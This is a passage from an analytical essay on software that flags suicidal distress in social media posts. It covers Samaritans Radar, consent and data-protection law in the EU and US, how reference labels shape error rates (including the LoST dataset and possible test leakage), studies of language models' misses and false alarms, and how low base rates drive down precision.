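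It is also unclear who decided which flags were genuine. *Samaritans Radar*, an entry from D&AD, a design organisation that gave the app an award, says that subscribers judged whether each tweet was a cry for help and that the app recorded their answers. If the 4% came from those answers, it depends on the opinions of followers, who can dismiss a serious tweet or ignore the email. The launch also attracted people who tweeted trigger phrases to test or mock the app. The Register's *Yes, Samaritans, the law does apply to you* (2014) reports that its writer set the app off with a joke. These tweets would have lowered the app's precision in its first days.

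Even if all 258 judgements were right, the sample is small enough that the true precision could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. The 4% estimate also doesn't measure missed cases. A keyword list that cannot detect sarcasm could well have had very low precision, but 4% is not a reliable measurement of it.

### Could followers already see the tweets?

Samaritans argued that Radar disclosed nothing, because an alert went only to a subscriber who "would have sight of it anyway". At the launch, Samaritans had told the media that user privacy was not an issue because all the data was public.

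This defence has some force. Practical Ethics asks why an app should make a moral difference when a worried friend could secretly read every tweet without one. Few people would blame a brother who checked his sister's account each morning after a bad month. If Radar had done only that, for one person at the request of someone close to her, the privacy objection would be weak.

But Responsible Data points out that tweets differ in how visible they are in practice, and that someone with few followers, writing while most of them sleep, can reasonably expect hardly anyone to read the tweet. Suppose four of the 150 followers in the example are awake and two scroll past her post. An alert sends it to every subscriber among the 150, separately from whatever else she wrote that night. Samaritans was right that its app did not change who was allowed to read the tweet, but the app was meant to get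 more of those people to read it.

An alert also adds a judgement to a tweet. The ICO told Samaritans that an email from a respected charity carries a lot of weight, so followers were unlikely to see a tweet the same way once the charity had linked it to possible distress. When the app misread a tweet, the alert gave followers false information about its author that they would not have got from reading the timeline.

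Finally, software removes the effort that limits how much people watch each other. A brother can follow one sister closely, but he could not read every tweet from 500 people. Radar did this for each subscriber for free. Baines, replying to a critic in the comments, said European data protection law came partly from the concern that computers can do things with even innocuous data that are far beyond human capability.

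The public status of the tweets therefore answers the complaint that Samaritans had revealed secrets. The complaints about inference, attention and scale remain.

### What asking first would change

Samaritans also argued that vital interests were at stake, which could exempt it from parts of data protection law. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014) replied that the processing could hardly be necessary to save lives when the app produced so many false alarms and the charity had no control over what a subscriber did next. Samaritans could have built the same app for people who agreed to have their tweets monitored. That design would also have fit the charity's aim of letting people lead the conversation at their own pace.

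Toomey objects that people at risk may be the least likely to sign up. Prothro's proposal to ask for the author's agreement after a post is flagged reduces this problem, because the operator can still scan everyone. The former partner in the example would learn nothing unless the woman agreed. But the program would still have inferred her state of mind without permission, and she might still write less if she knew about it.

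People could also consent in advance. Someone who has had suicidal thoughts before could choose one friend to receive alerts, and do so while well. This would keep alerts from going to the wrong person and make the friend's concern harder to dismiss as automatic, but it would help only people who expect to need it. Researchers could test Toomey's guess by offering such a scheme to people who have completed a clinical questionnaire and comparing how many at high and low risk accept.

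### Hospitals and platforms under different rules

Mason Marks, a legal scholar, broadens the objection from consent to accountability in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019). He distinguishes two practices in the United States that use similar methods. Medical suicide prediction analyses patients' records, usually within the healthcare system, while social suicide prediction infers risk from what people do elsewhere, including on social media.

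HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, protects the records that hospitals use, and the Common Rule protects the people whom researchers study. An ethics board must approve a study before it starts, and researchers usually publish their methods and results. Marks found that in 2019 most medical prediction models were still used for research rather than care because they made too many errors.

Platforms face almost none of this regulation. Facebook's internal ethics board reviewed projects only when the company chose, and the company did not publish the results. The company's software led to at least 3,500 wellness checks in the United States and abroad. When Marks asked what had happened on those visits, a spokeswoman, Emily Cain, said the company usually didn't know because first responders tend to keep outcomes confidential. Facebook therefore had little means of learning whether its flags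 were right. Marks also warns that in countries where attempting suicide is a crime, a flag could expose someone to a fine or prison.

Marks suggests, more speculatively, that Facebook might scan private messages for suicidal intent. This inference is based on Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 statement that the company's software scanned them, which does not establish that it looked for suicidal intent.

The contrast also supports requiring consent less than it may seem to. HIPAA lets a hospital use a patient's records for treatment without asking permission each time, and lets it warn others about a serious and imminent threat. A patient may never have agreed to a particular risk score, but does have a clinician who owes duties of care and can ask questions before acting. Marks's comparison is a strong argument for independent review of platforms and published results, and someone who supports wide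 flagging could accept both.

### The law in Europe

In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, forbids organisations to process data concerning health unless an exception applies. Article 4 defines such data to include information about mental health.

The EU's Court of Justice has read the protected categories broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about publishing the names of officials' partners online, it held that Article 9 covers such data because a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. By the same reasoning, a score suggesting that someone has suicidal thoughts would be health data even when it is a false alarm.

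Three of the exceptions matter most for scanning posts:

- *Explicit consent.* The person must agree specifically to this use of their data. Accepting general terms of service is unlikely to be enough.
- *Data the person has manifestly made public.* This may cover a public post. It is much harder to apply to the program's conclusion, which the author never published.
- *Vital interests.* This applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. It could cover an unconscious person after an emergency call, but hardly the routine scanning of millions of people who are awake and typing.

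The last exception is narrower than the one Samaritans relied on, because British law in 2014 also let an organisation invoke vital interests if it could not reasonably be expected to obtain consent.

These rules help explain why Facebook excluded the EU in 2017, when the GDPR was already law but did not yet apply. Marks gives no reason for the exclusion, but the privacy talks that Mosseri mentioned are consistent with this legal difficulty. Asking every user for explicit consent would have made the system opt-in instead of universal.

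The 2020 restriction kept EU posts away from reviewers, which protected privacy but left the program's mistakes uncorrected. Human review means that a stranger reads a distressed person's post and considers their mental state.

EU countries can also create exceptions in their own law for reasons of substantial public interest. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 contains an exception that could help platforms. It allows organisations to process health data without consent to protect children, or adults at risk, from harm, if asking for consent would undermine that protection. This may be one reason Meta could introduce its full system in Britain in 2022.

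Meta's parental alerts of 2026 are easier to justify under EU law, because Meta could argue that a teenager who accepts supervision has given explicit consent. Consent must be free and specific, so the argument is weaker if the teenager accepted under pressure from a parent or if the request did not mention these alerts. Age complicates the argument further. Below a limit that each country sets between 13 and 16, a parent must give or authorise a child's consent to online services, so the person who receives the alert may also be the one who approves it.

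### The law in the United States

American law depends much more on who holds the information. HIPAA covers healthcare providers, health insurers and the firms that handle data for them. The same inference about a person is therefore protected health information in a hospital's records but ordinary company data on a social network. Marks found in 2019 that the agencies overseeing consumer businesses, such as the Federal Trade Commission, had taken little or no interest in suicide prediction.

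Federal law also makes it easy for companies to contact the police. The Stored Communications Act generally restricts companies from disclosing users' messages, but it lets them give the contents to the authorities without the user's consent or a court order if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy for the programs whose flags companies act on.

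Some states have since moved closer to the European approach. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that companies infer about consumers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect this information unless it is necessary for a product or service the consumer has requested. It is debatable whether opening a social media account counts as requesting suicide detection, though a platform might argue that keeping users safe is part of the service. A company that scans posts nationwide therefore has to consider whether it needs consent in Washington, which it did not have to do under HIPAA.

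## Whether posts reveal a person's state of mind

When a program flags someone as distressed, European law treats the flag as information about that person's health, even if the flag is wrong. Researchers count wrong flags by comparing them with reference labels, so a program's error rate is only as reliable as those labels. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), an overview by researchers who built programs to predict depression from social media, still lists the clinical validity of such programs as an open question.

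### Five kinds of reference label

Suppose a 24-year-old man has thought about suicide on most days this month and has told nobody. On Reddit he writes about football and occasionally adds "another awful week". Researchers could label him in five ways.

If a suicidal person's posts show no sign of it, an annotator who reads them will probably label that person as well. Annotators also disagree with each other. In *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (Yang, Leonard and colleagues, 2025), five people from computer science, four of them undergraduates, sorted about 2,500 Reddit posts into four levels of suicide risk. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.56, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The best program reached an F1 of 0.75 when scored against their labels.

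Researchers could label people by the forums they post in. A suicidal man who posts about football would then be put in the comparison group, while his sister would count as suicidal if she asked on r/SuicideWatch how to help him. Kallstenius and colleagues, who used labels of this kind, accept that some posts in every category come from people who do not have the condition.

Researchers could search for posts that state a diagnosis. *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter* gives an example from earlier research, the tweet "I was diagnosed with depression today". Such a search finds people who have seen a clinician and said so in public, but it would miss someone who has done neither.

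A clinical questionnaire asks people directly about suicidal thoughts, so it would identify a person who has them and answers honestly, whatever that person had posted. But studies that use questionnaires tend to be small, because researchers have to recruit volunteers and persuade them to share their posts.

Finally, they could look for a diagnosis in his hospital record. A clinician's assessment is better evidence than a stranger's reading of a post, but he has never been to a clinic. *Detecting suicide risk among U.S. servicemembers and veterans* (Zuromski, Low and colleagues, 2024) cites research on US Army soldiers who died by suicide. Only about a quarter had seen a mental health professional in their last month, and suicide risk was missing from the records of about 85% of these soldiers.

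Four of the five labels would therefore put the man among people who are well. The researchers would record a false alarm if a program flagged him from subtle signs in his writing, and a correct decision if it did not.

### How students labelled posts for low self-esteem

The LoST dataset is a good example of labelling by annotators because Garg, Gaur and colleagues (2023) published their rules and difficulties in *LoST*. They collected 200 posts a day from r/depression and r/SuicideWatch between 2 December 2021 and 4 January 2022. They removed general messages of support and posts that expressed suicidal thoughts without any cause or consequence, such as one that said only that its author no longer wanted to live. This left 4,357 posts. They then dropped the quarter that were longer than 300 words, leaving 3,251.

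LoST leaves out short, unexplained statements of suicidal thoughts, so a score on it doesn't measure how well a program finds them. These are among the posts an operator would most want to catch. LoST also has no posts from ordinary feeds. The posts marked as free of low self-esteem come from the same two distress forums as the rest, so a test on LoST cannot show how often a program would wrongly flag an ordinary post, such as a joke about homework.

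A clinical psychologist and a language researcher wrote the labelling rules for LoST, drawing on questionnaires such as the Rosenberg scale, in which people rate ten statements about their own self-worth. In LoST, annotators apply these ideas to posts written by strangers. The rules also ask them whether a post shows signs of low self-esteem that raise alarm about suicide or self-harm, which combines two different states in one label.

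The two experts separately labelled 50 posts and faced dilemmas over 40% of them. They wrote further rules to settle these, then trained three postgraduate students for eight hours. The students labelled 50 posts a day in separate rooms, and a majority vote decided each label. Their agreement was 0.785 on Fleiss' kappa, and they marked 22.4% of the posts as showing low self-esteem.

That is high agreement for such a subjective task, but it measures how consistently three people applied the same rules after the same training. If a rule is wrong, all three can follow it and reach the same wrong answer.

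One of the added rules covers past low self-esteem. In the example, the writer says they used to be boring and unattractive and nobody liked them, but they are now celebrating New Year with friends "where everyone likes me". The experts marked this post as showing low self-esteem, reasoning that the acceptance might be temporary and the poor self-image might return after the celebration.

The label has some basis, since self-esteem that depends on other people's approval may well be fragile. But the writer feels liked at the time of the post, and the label rests on a guess about what happens after the party. The writer might have had an ordinary score on the Rosenberg self-esteem scale that evening. The experts applied a stricter standard to another post, whose author felt left out by friends who had lied about their plans. They marked it as free of low self-esteem because they did not want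 to assume that other people's opinions had changed the writer's view of themselves.

The rule also affects the error figures. Under LoST, a program that doesn't flag the New Year post has missed a case, and one that flags it is correct. Someone who thinks the writer is fine would count the first program as correct and the second as raising a false alarm.

### What reworded copies did to the scores

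Garg and colleagues tested several programs on LoST, including the language model BERT. They used tenfold cross-validation, dividing the posts into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until each part had served as the test.

On the original posts, BERT's precision was 0.57 and its sensitivity 0.62. In 1,000 such posts, about 224 would carry the low self-esteem label. BERT would find 139 of them, miss 85 and raise about 105 false alarms. Its accuracy was 81%, compared with 78% for a program that flagged nothing. The LSTM, an older type of network, had an accuracy of 77% and found 26% of the posts with the label.

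Garg and colleagues then added two reworded copies of each of the 729 positive posts. They made one by swapping, inserting and deleting words, and the other by translating the post into French and back. The translation turned "I am good for nothing and thus, jobless since two years" into "I'm good for nothing and therefore out of work for two years." BERT's scores rose sharply with the copies added.

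| BERT on LoST | Original posts | With reworded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Sensitivity | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Specificity | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Adding copies to the training posts is a normal way to help a program learn a rare category, but putting them among the test posts is a problem. If BERT trains on the French version of a post and is then tested on the original, it can recognise the sentence without having learned anything general about low self-esteem.

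Garg and colleagues do not state whether they made the copies before or after dividing the posts, but their figures show that the test posts included copies. If 22.4% of the test posts had been positive, as in the original data, a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.84 would give a precision of about 0.63. Their precision of 0.78 is possible only if positive posts made up closer to 40% of the test posts.

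That does not prove that versions of the same post ended up in both the training and test sets. The researchers could have divided the original posts first and then reworded the positive ones within each part. But if they pooled all the versions and divided them at random into ten parts, about 99% of the positive test posts would have had at least one other version in the training set. This would also explain why nearly all of the improvement was in finding positive posts, the only ones with multiple versions. The code is public, so someone could settle the matter by rerunning the test with all versions of a post in the same part. Until then, 0.57 and 0.62 are the safer figures.

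Other researchers have handled this more carefully. Zuromski and colleagues also added invented posts to their training data, but they removed them from the test set and kept all of a user's posts on one side of the split. Kallstenius and colleagues reworded some posts before dividing them into training and test sets, then measured how the overlap affected accuracy. Only 166 of their 12,178 test posts closely resembled a training post. The program was right on 96.4% of those and 91.8% of the rest, so the overlap barely changed overall accuracy. In LoST, the overlap could have affected almost every positive post.

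Garg and colleagues avoided the issue in a later version of the dataset, published in 2024, which has 2,174 posts and no reworded copies. The best program was MentalBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on mental health posts from Reddit. Its precision was 0.65 and its sensitivity 0.72. In a test of 435 posts, this means it flagged about 100, 35 of them wrongly, and missed about 25 that it should have flagged.

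Garg and colleagues also labelled 200 posts from another Reddit dataset under the same rules. MentalBERT's precision there rose to 0.92, but its sensitivity fell to 0.48. The published figures fit a test with 25 positive posts, in which the program found 12, missed 13 and raised one false alarm. The sample is tiny, but the program's errors were mostly missed cases here and mostly false alarms on the first dataset, even though the website and labelling rules were the same.

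The follow-up also examined which words had driven the decisions. For MentalBERT, these words overlapped mostly with passages that annotators had marked as signs of low self-esteem, but some overlapped with descriptions of upsetting events. A program that responds to such descriptions can flag someone who is going through a break-up but whose self-esteem is intact. Garg and colleagues give another difficult example, in which someone writes that they are "not a terrible person". A program that gives weight to "terrible" and "person" could take this to mean the opposite.

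### What the high scores in the 2026 review measure

Most research on suicide risk reports the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen person with suicidal thoughts a higher score than a randomly chosen person without them. A program that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. For example, three people with suicidal thoughts might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two people without them might score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs with one person from each group, the program ranks all but 0.4 against 0.6 correctly, so its AUC is five-sixths, or 0.83.

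The AUC does not depend on any threshold, so it is convenient for comparing programs but does not show how many people a program would miss or wrongly flag once an operator has chosen a threshold. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) similarly criticizes evaluations of language models, which seldom report sensitivity and specificity at thresholds that would matter to a clinician.

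A November 2026 review by García-Martínez and colleagues found AUCs above 0.90 in some of its 18 studies. The reviewers also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that its design made the program look better or worse than it is. They rated 13 studies at high risk and the other five at unclear risk. The most common weaknesses were in the analysis, where 11 studies were at high risk. These weaknesses included small samples, no test on independent data, and too little separation between the data used to build a program and the data used to test it. The reviewers also thought that 14 of the studies applied poorly to ordinary social media users.

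A high risk of bias does not show that a particular figure is wrong. But the studies' results do seem to follow the type of label. These are some of the scores in the review:

| Who or what the researchers tested | Source of the label | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 57,306 texts from Twitter and collections of suicidal posts | Labels that came with the texts | 0.995 |
| About 3,200 Twitter users | Tweets expressing suicidal thoughts | 0.88 |
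| 466 people in two survey groups | Survey answers | 0.80 |
| 142 Instagram users | Survey answers | 0.76 |
| 841 users, judged from the images they posted | Screening questionnaire | 0.72 |
| 117 users of the Chinese site Weibo who had written about suicide | Questionnaire on suicide risk | 0.61 |

García-Martínez and colleagues warn against ranking the studies because the studies differ in much more than their labels. In the top study, about half of the texts were suicidal, a far higher share than in an ordinary feed. That study also classified texts, while most of the others classified people.

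The rows on Twitter users and survey groups make a better comparison because they concern the same program, SAIPH. In *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation*, the 2020 study that introduced it, a user counted as suicidal if they had tweeted about suicidal thoughts, and the AUC was 0.88. When researchers later compared SAIPH's scores with people's survey answers, the combined AUC was 0.80. The drop could have other causes, such as age, since one survey group had an average age of 49 and the 2020 study had found that SAIPH became less accurate with age. Still, 0.80 against people's own answers is a respectable result, and it is the best evidence in the review that posts carry information about suicidal thoughts.

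### Asking people compared with reading their posts

Two older studies show in more detail how the label changes what counts as an error. Their programs are outdated, but the problem with the labels remains.

Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2020) recruited American adults online for *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts*. The volunteers completed the Columbia scale, a standard questionnaire on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and shared up to a year of Facebook posts. The final sample was 1,002 people with 83,292 posts. Of these people, 36% reported at least a wish to be dead or some suicidal thoughts, and 13% reported suicidal thoughts that included a method, an intention or a plan. Both shares are much higher than in the general population.

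A program that predicted suicide risk directly from posts reached an AUC of about 0.62. The researchers then built one that learned to estimate personality traits from the posts, then loneliness and worry, then depression and anxiety, and finally suicide risk. It used the volunteers' answers on all of these during training, but only their posts in the test. Its AUC was 0.75 for people with any suicidal thoughts and 0.70 for the more serious group. Ophir and colleagues cite a review of 50 years of attempts to predict suicide risk from other information, in which the AUC was below 0.60.

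They then searched the posts of the 33 at-risk people whom the program had correctly identified in one test. Forms of the words "suicide", "kill" and "die" appeared 72 times, but only one was in a message directly related to suicide. The rest were in remarks such as "my back is killing me". These users posted more negative words, swearing and physical complaints, while users without suicidal thoughts wrote more about friends, celebrations and religion.

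An annotator who read those 33 people's posts would probably have marked nearly all of them as not suicidal. If the labels had come from annotators, the program's correct detections would have counted as false alarms. The result supports the hope that software can find people who never mention suicide, but an AUC of 0.75 is far from reliable.

Many of the study's volunteers posted too little for such a program to assess. Of those who passed the quality checks, 335 had posted nothing, and the researchers excluded another 648 with fewer than ten posts, which left about half. In practice, the program would mostly miss distress in people who seldom post, and the published AUC does not count these missed cases. The labels are also imperfect because they come from an online questionnaire, which is less accurate than an interview.

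Zuromski and colleagues labelled posts from RallyPoint, a social network for the US military, without questioning the people who wrote them. They used 8,449 posts, 482 of which they had invented. Software first picked out posts that were likely to mention suicide, and trained readers then marked those in which the writer explicitly described their own suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The readers had to learn the community's language, such as "I'm afraid I'll become one of the 22 a day", which refers to a widely quoted figure for suicides among veterans. On posts not used to train it, the program had a sensitivity of 0.85, a specificity of 0.96 and a precision of 0.64.

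These figures are better than Ophir's, but the task was easier. Recognising that a post mentions suicidal thoughts mostly requires understanding what the post says, whereas Ophir's program had to infer thoughts that people had not written down.

Zuromski and colleagues also read through the errors. The readers had marked all 16 missed posts as suicidal, but most were ambiguous. One writer said they would never tell a doctor that they had had suicidal thoughts, which may or may not mean that they had. The researchers also read 16 of the false alarms, all of which mentioned either a risk factor, such as depression or post-traumatic stress, or something related to suicide, such as being bullied and told to kill oneself. These posts counted as false alarms because the label required an explicit statement. Nobody asked the writers whether they had had suicidal thoughts, and some may well have.

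### How language models divide their errors

Two studies from 2026 tested GPT-4o mini on this kind of task, and the model made opposite mistakes in each.

In the comparison by Kallstenius and colleagues described earlier, the model missed about a third of the posts labelled as suicidal ideation. Some of these misses may matter less than they seem to, because the model had to sort posts into nine categories. A suicidal post that it labelled as depression counted as a miss, although an operator who flagged both categories would have caught it. The figures also depend on how researchers ask the question. When Kallstenius and colleagues asked a specially trained version of the model to answer with a letter instead of the category's name, its accuracy dropped by about 14 percentage points, a problem they corrected before publication. That version and the older classifier together missed 37 of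 2,000 posts, but the classifier alone missed only 40, and the difference could be due to chance.

Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, studied what consenting teenagers typed on their phones, including private messages and web searches. Staff labelled 171,468 entries from 22 of them and found 749 that concerned suicide. GPT-4o mini, given instructions and a few examples, had a sensitivity of 0.86 and a precision of 0.36, so it missed about 105 entries and raised more than 1,100 false alarms. A list of phrases that the researchers had adapted to teenage slang missed about as many entries but had a precision of 0.57, so it raised far fewer false alarms.

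Precision was low partly because the target made up only 0.44% of entries. The tasks also differed, as one required a choice among nine labels and the other a yes-or-no answer. A language model may therefore mostly miss people in one setting and mostly flag too many in another, so an operator would need to test it on the texts and the question it will face.

In Bloom and colleagues' next step, staff read all 8,247 entries that the phrase list had flagged from one group of teenagers, and found that only 53% concerned suicide. Of those that did, about 20% were jokes or exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms" ("kill myself"). Only 14.5% were sincere statements about the teenager's own current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. GPT-4o mini missed about a third of these statements, and two-thirds of the entries it picked out were not such statements.

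The researchers also knew from clinical assessments which teenagers had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Those teenagers were no more likely than the others to joke about suicide, but the odds that one of their entries was a sincere, current, first-person statement were about three times as high. This is good evidence that what people write is connected to their state of mind, provided the reader can tell sincerity from humour. Even the clinicians who helped label the entries found it hard to judge intent without more context.

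Among teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, 31 of 99 had typed something that referred to their own suicidal behaviour, compared with one of the 41 others. About two-thirds of those with such a history therefore never mentioned any suicidal behaviour of their own, even in private, though some of them may have had only suicidal thoughts. About 12% of the entries concerning suicide were in places such as search engines and notes, which a scan of posts would not reach.

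The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o mini and may well be better at distinguishing jokes from pleas for help. But a more capable model still cannot recover what people never typed. If posts are labeled by the name of the forum they appear in, it may even score worse, because it will correctly classify the man's sister as not suicidal and the researchers will count that as a miss.

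### Using a program on another platform

Operators often want to apply a program to posts from a site other than the one that supplied its training data. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained four BERT-type language models on 35,556 posts from a public collection, labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress. The AUC was above 0.98 on held-out posts from the same collection, but fell to about 0.60 on tweets. On Reddit comments it was between 0.64 and 0.69, excluding one model that had already trained on the Reddit data.

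Some of that fall comes from the labels. The Reddit comments and tweets were labelled for emotions, and Pall and Yadav converted sadness to depression, fear to anxiety and anger to stress. Someone who tweets that they are sad about a football result would then count as depressed, and a program that correctly did not flag them would be marked wrong. Pall and Yadav call the conversion a rough approximation. The training posts were also longer, averaging 118 words, although the models read only the beginning of the longer ones. The Reddit comments averaged 14 words and the tweets 19. The study therefore shows that a score near 0.98 can fall sharply when the texts and labels change, but it cannot show how much of the fall is due to the platform.

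The models' confidence scores were also unreliable. On tweets, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy averaged about 50 percentage points, compared with 6 on the original collection. The same threshold, such as 0.8, could therefore give very different results on different sites. Pall and Yadav greatly reduced the gap by rescaling the scores with a small set of labelled posts from the new site, but this did not help the models tell the categories apart.

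Further training on those labelled posts, 625 from Reddit or 286 from Twitter, raised the average AUC by about 0.22. However, the models could also have learned the new labelling rules from this training, including the rule that sadness counts as depression. A cleaner test would be to give users of two sites the same clinical questionnaire and see whether a program trained on one group worked on the other.

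### Differences between groups of people

A program that works well on average can work much worse for some groups. The clearest evidence comes from *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024), a study of Facebook users in the United States. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, a program that predicted depression well among white users was less than a third as predictive among Black users. Its predictions for them remained poor even when the researchers trained it on posts by Black users.

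Some of the best-known signs of depression did not carry over to Black users. *Depression in Black People Goes Unnoticed by AI Models* (Wojcik, 2024) lists among these the use of "I" and certain types of words, including self-critical ones. Much of the field, including LoST, looks for this kind of language. Rai and colleagues measured how well language predicted depression and did not count missed cases or false alarms. But if depressed Black users show fewer of the expected signs, a program with one threshold for everybody will probably miss more of their cases.

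This kind of gap is easy to overlook. If annotators had labeled users by looking for the same signs as the program, they too would have missed many depressed Black users, and the program would have seemed to work equally well for everyone. Kallstenius and colleagues could not have found a gap because the posts they used came without any information about who wrote them.

Bloom and colleagues compared groups of teenagers and found that their phrase list flagged more entries from girls, sexual and gender minorities, white teenagers and younger teenagers. They do not know whether these teenagers wrote about suicide more often or the list better suited their way of writing. To find out, staff would need to label a random sample of entries from each group, including entries the list had not flagged.

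The samples are also uneven. In the 2026 review, women made up 63% to 100% of participants in the studies that reported gender, although men die by suicide at much higher rates. Zuromski's sample, which was 86% male, is a useful exception, but it comes from a single military network.

Sunny Rai, who led the study on race, gives two possible reasons for the result. Researchers may need more data to learn how depression appears in Black users' writing, or Black users may keep signs of depression off social media because of stigma. More posts would help with the first problem but not the second, because a model can't detect signs that aren't in the posts.

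## How rare cases and the choice of threshold determine the errors

Even if the reference labels were right and a program worked equally well for every group of users, most of its flags on an ordinary social network could be wrong. People in distress are a small minority of those scanned, so a low error rate among everyone else still produces many false alarms.

### From sensitivity and specificity to precision

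A hypothetical platform has one million users, and 0.5% of them, or 5,000 people, have suicidal thoughts. Its program for detecting these users has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 4,000 of the 5,000 and misses the other 1,000. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 995,000 users without suicidal thoughts, which is 49,750 people. Of the 53,750 flags, 4,000 are correct, a precision of about 7%.

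The same calculation works for any program:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line is the share of all users whom the program flags correctly. The bottom line adds the share whom it flags wrongly.

Suppose the program instead scans a million members of distress forums, 20% of whom have suicidal thoughts. It flags 160,000 people correctly and 40,000 wrongly, so its precision is 80%. A researcher who tested it there could accurately report that figure, but more than nine in ten flags would be wrong if an operator then ran the program on the first platform.

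Better sensitivity hardly improves precision on the first platform. A program that found all 5,000 people would still have a precision of only 9%. Raising specificity to 99% without changing sensitivity would increase precision to 29%, and raising it to 99.9% would increase precision to 80%.

The calculation is quicker with the *positive likelihood ratio*, which is sensitivity divided by the share of unaffected people who are flagged. Here it is 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16, so a flag is 16 times as likely for someone with suicidal thoughts as for someone without. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. A base rate of 0.5% means odds of 1 to 199, which become 16 to 199 after a flag, a probability of about 7%. A base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, which become 16 to 4, or 80%.

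Garg and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on LoST, a set of Reddit posts labelled for low self-esteem. On those posts its sensitivity was 0.62 and its specificity 0.86, a likelihood ratio of about 4.4. With 22.4% of posts carrying the label, these figures imply a precision of 56%, close to the 57% they measured. Suppose the classifier had the same sensitivity and specificity on another site where only 2% of posts qualified. Among 10,000 posts, it would find 124 of the 200 that qualified, miss 76 and raise 1,372 false alarms, so its precision would be about 8%. XLNet, the model with the highest precision on the original posts, would reach only about 10%.

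Both calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same on the new site, but they may change. LoST contains only posts from distress forums, and a program would probably reject a recipe or a football result more easily than those posts. If specificity rose to 98%, precision at the 2% base rate would be 39%. But sensitivity could fall, as it did when Garg and colleagues tried a later classifier on posts from a different dataset.

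### How rare the cases are on a real service

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) put the number of such users at about 1.2 million.

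A weekly scan of those users with the hypothetical program's sensitivity and specificity would find 960,000 of the 1.2 million, miss 240,000 and wrongly flag about 40 million others. Precision would be just over 2%. For half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

GPT-4o mini had a specificity of about 99.3% on the teenagers' phone entries in Bloom and colleagues' study, yet nearly two-thirds of its flags were wrong because so few entries concerned suicide.

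When cases are rare, their base rate is hard to measure. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its figures a lot, and that its detection system must allow some false positives to find a useful share of cases. If the true share of users were 0.15%, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag 0.12% of users correctly and another 0.10% wrongly, overstating the true share by almost half. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates for its detector, so readers cannot tell whether its 0.15% figure is too high or too low.

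The share of people counted as distressed also depends on the period measured. NIMH's figure of 5.5% of American adults with serious thoughts of suicide covers a year, while OpenAI's covers a week. An operator who uses the yearly figure to judge a program that scans one week of posts will expect far too many correct flags.

### Predicting suicide from health records

The largest body of evidence on precision comes from programs that predict who will die by suicide or receive hospital treatment for self-harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of these programs, which worked mostly from electronic health records, insurance claims and national registers, not from social media posts. The review excluded studies whose only outcome was suicidal thoughts and studies that relied on people's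 own reports. Its figures therefore cannot show how well a program detects distress in what someone writes.

| What the programs predicted | Study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm | Case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
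| Suicide or self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

A cohort study looks at which patients in a whole group later come to harm. A case-control study compares people who have come to harm with people who have not, often in equal numbers, which makes harm look far more common than it is. In one American study in the review, about half of the 342 patients had received treatment for self-harm, and the program's precision was 86%. At the yearly rate of 2.1% that Spittal and colleagues estimated from the cohort studies, its precision would be about 12%. They adjusted precision to this rate before calculating the case-control figure in the table.

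They also calculated the precision of a program with a likelihood ratio of 10 in different populations. About 0.01% of the general population die by suicide in a year. A flag raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to 10 to 9,999, so precision is 0.1%, or about 1,000 false alarms for every correct flag. Among people who have left hospital after treatment for self-harm, 2% die by suicide within a year, so precision is 17%. About 16% of this group harm themselves again, and precision for that outcome is 66%.

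Spittal and colleagues conclude that these programs are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who should get intensive treatment. In the cohort studies, the programs rated more than half of the people who later came to harm as low risk. The reviewers judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. The reviewers also made choices that favoured the programs, such as using the longest follow-up period when a study reported several.

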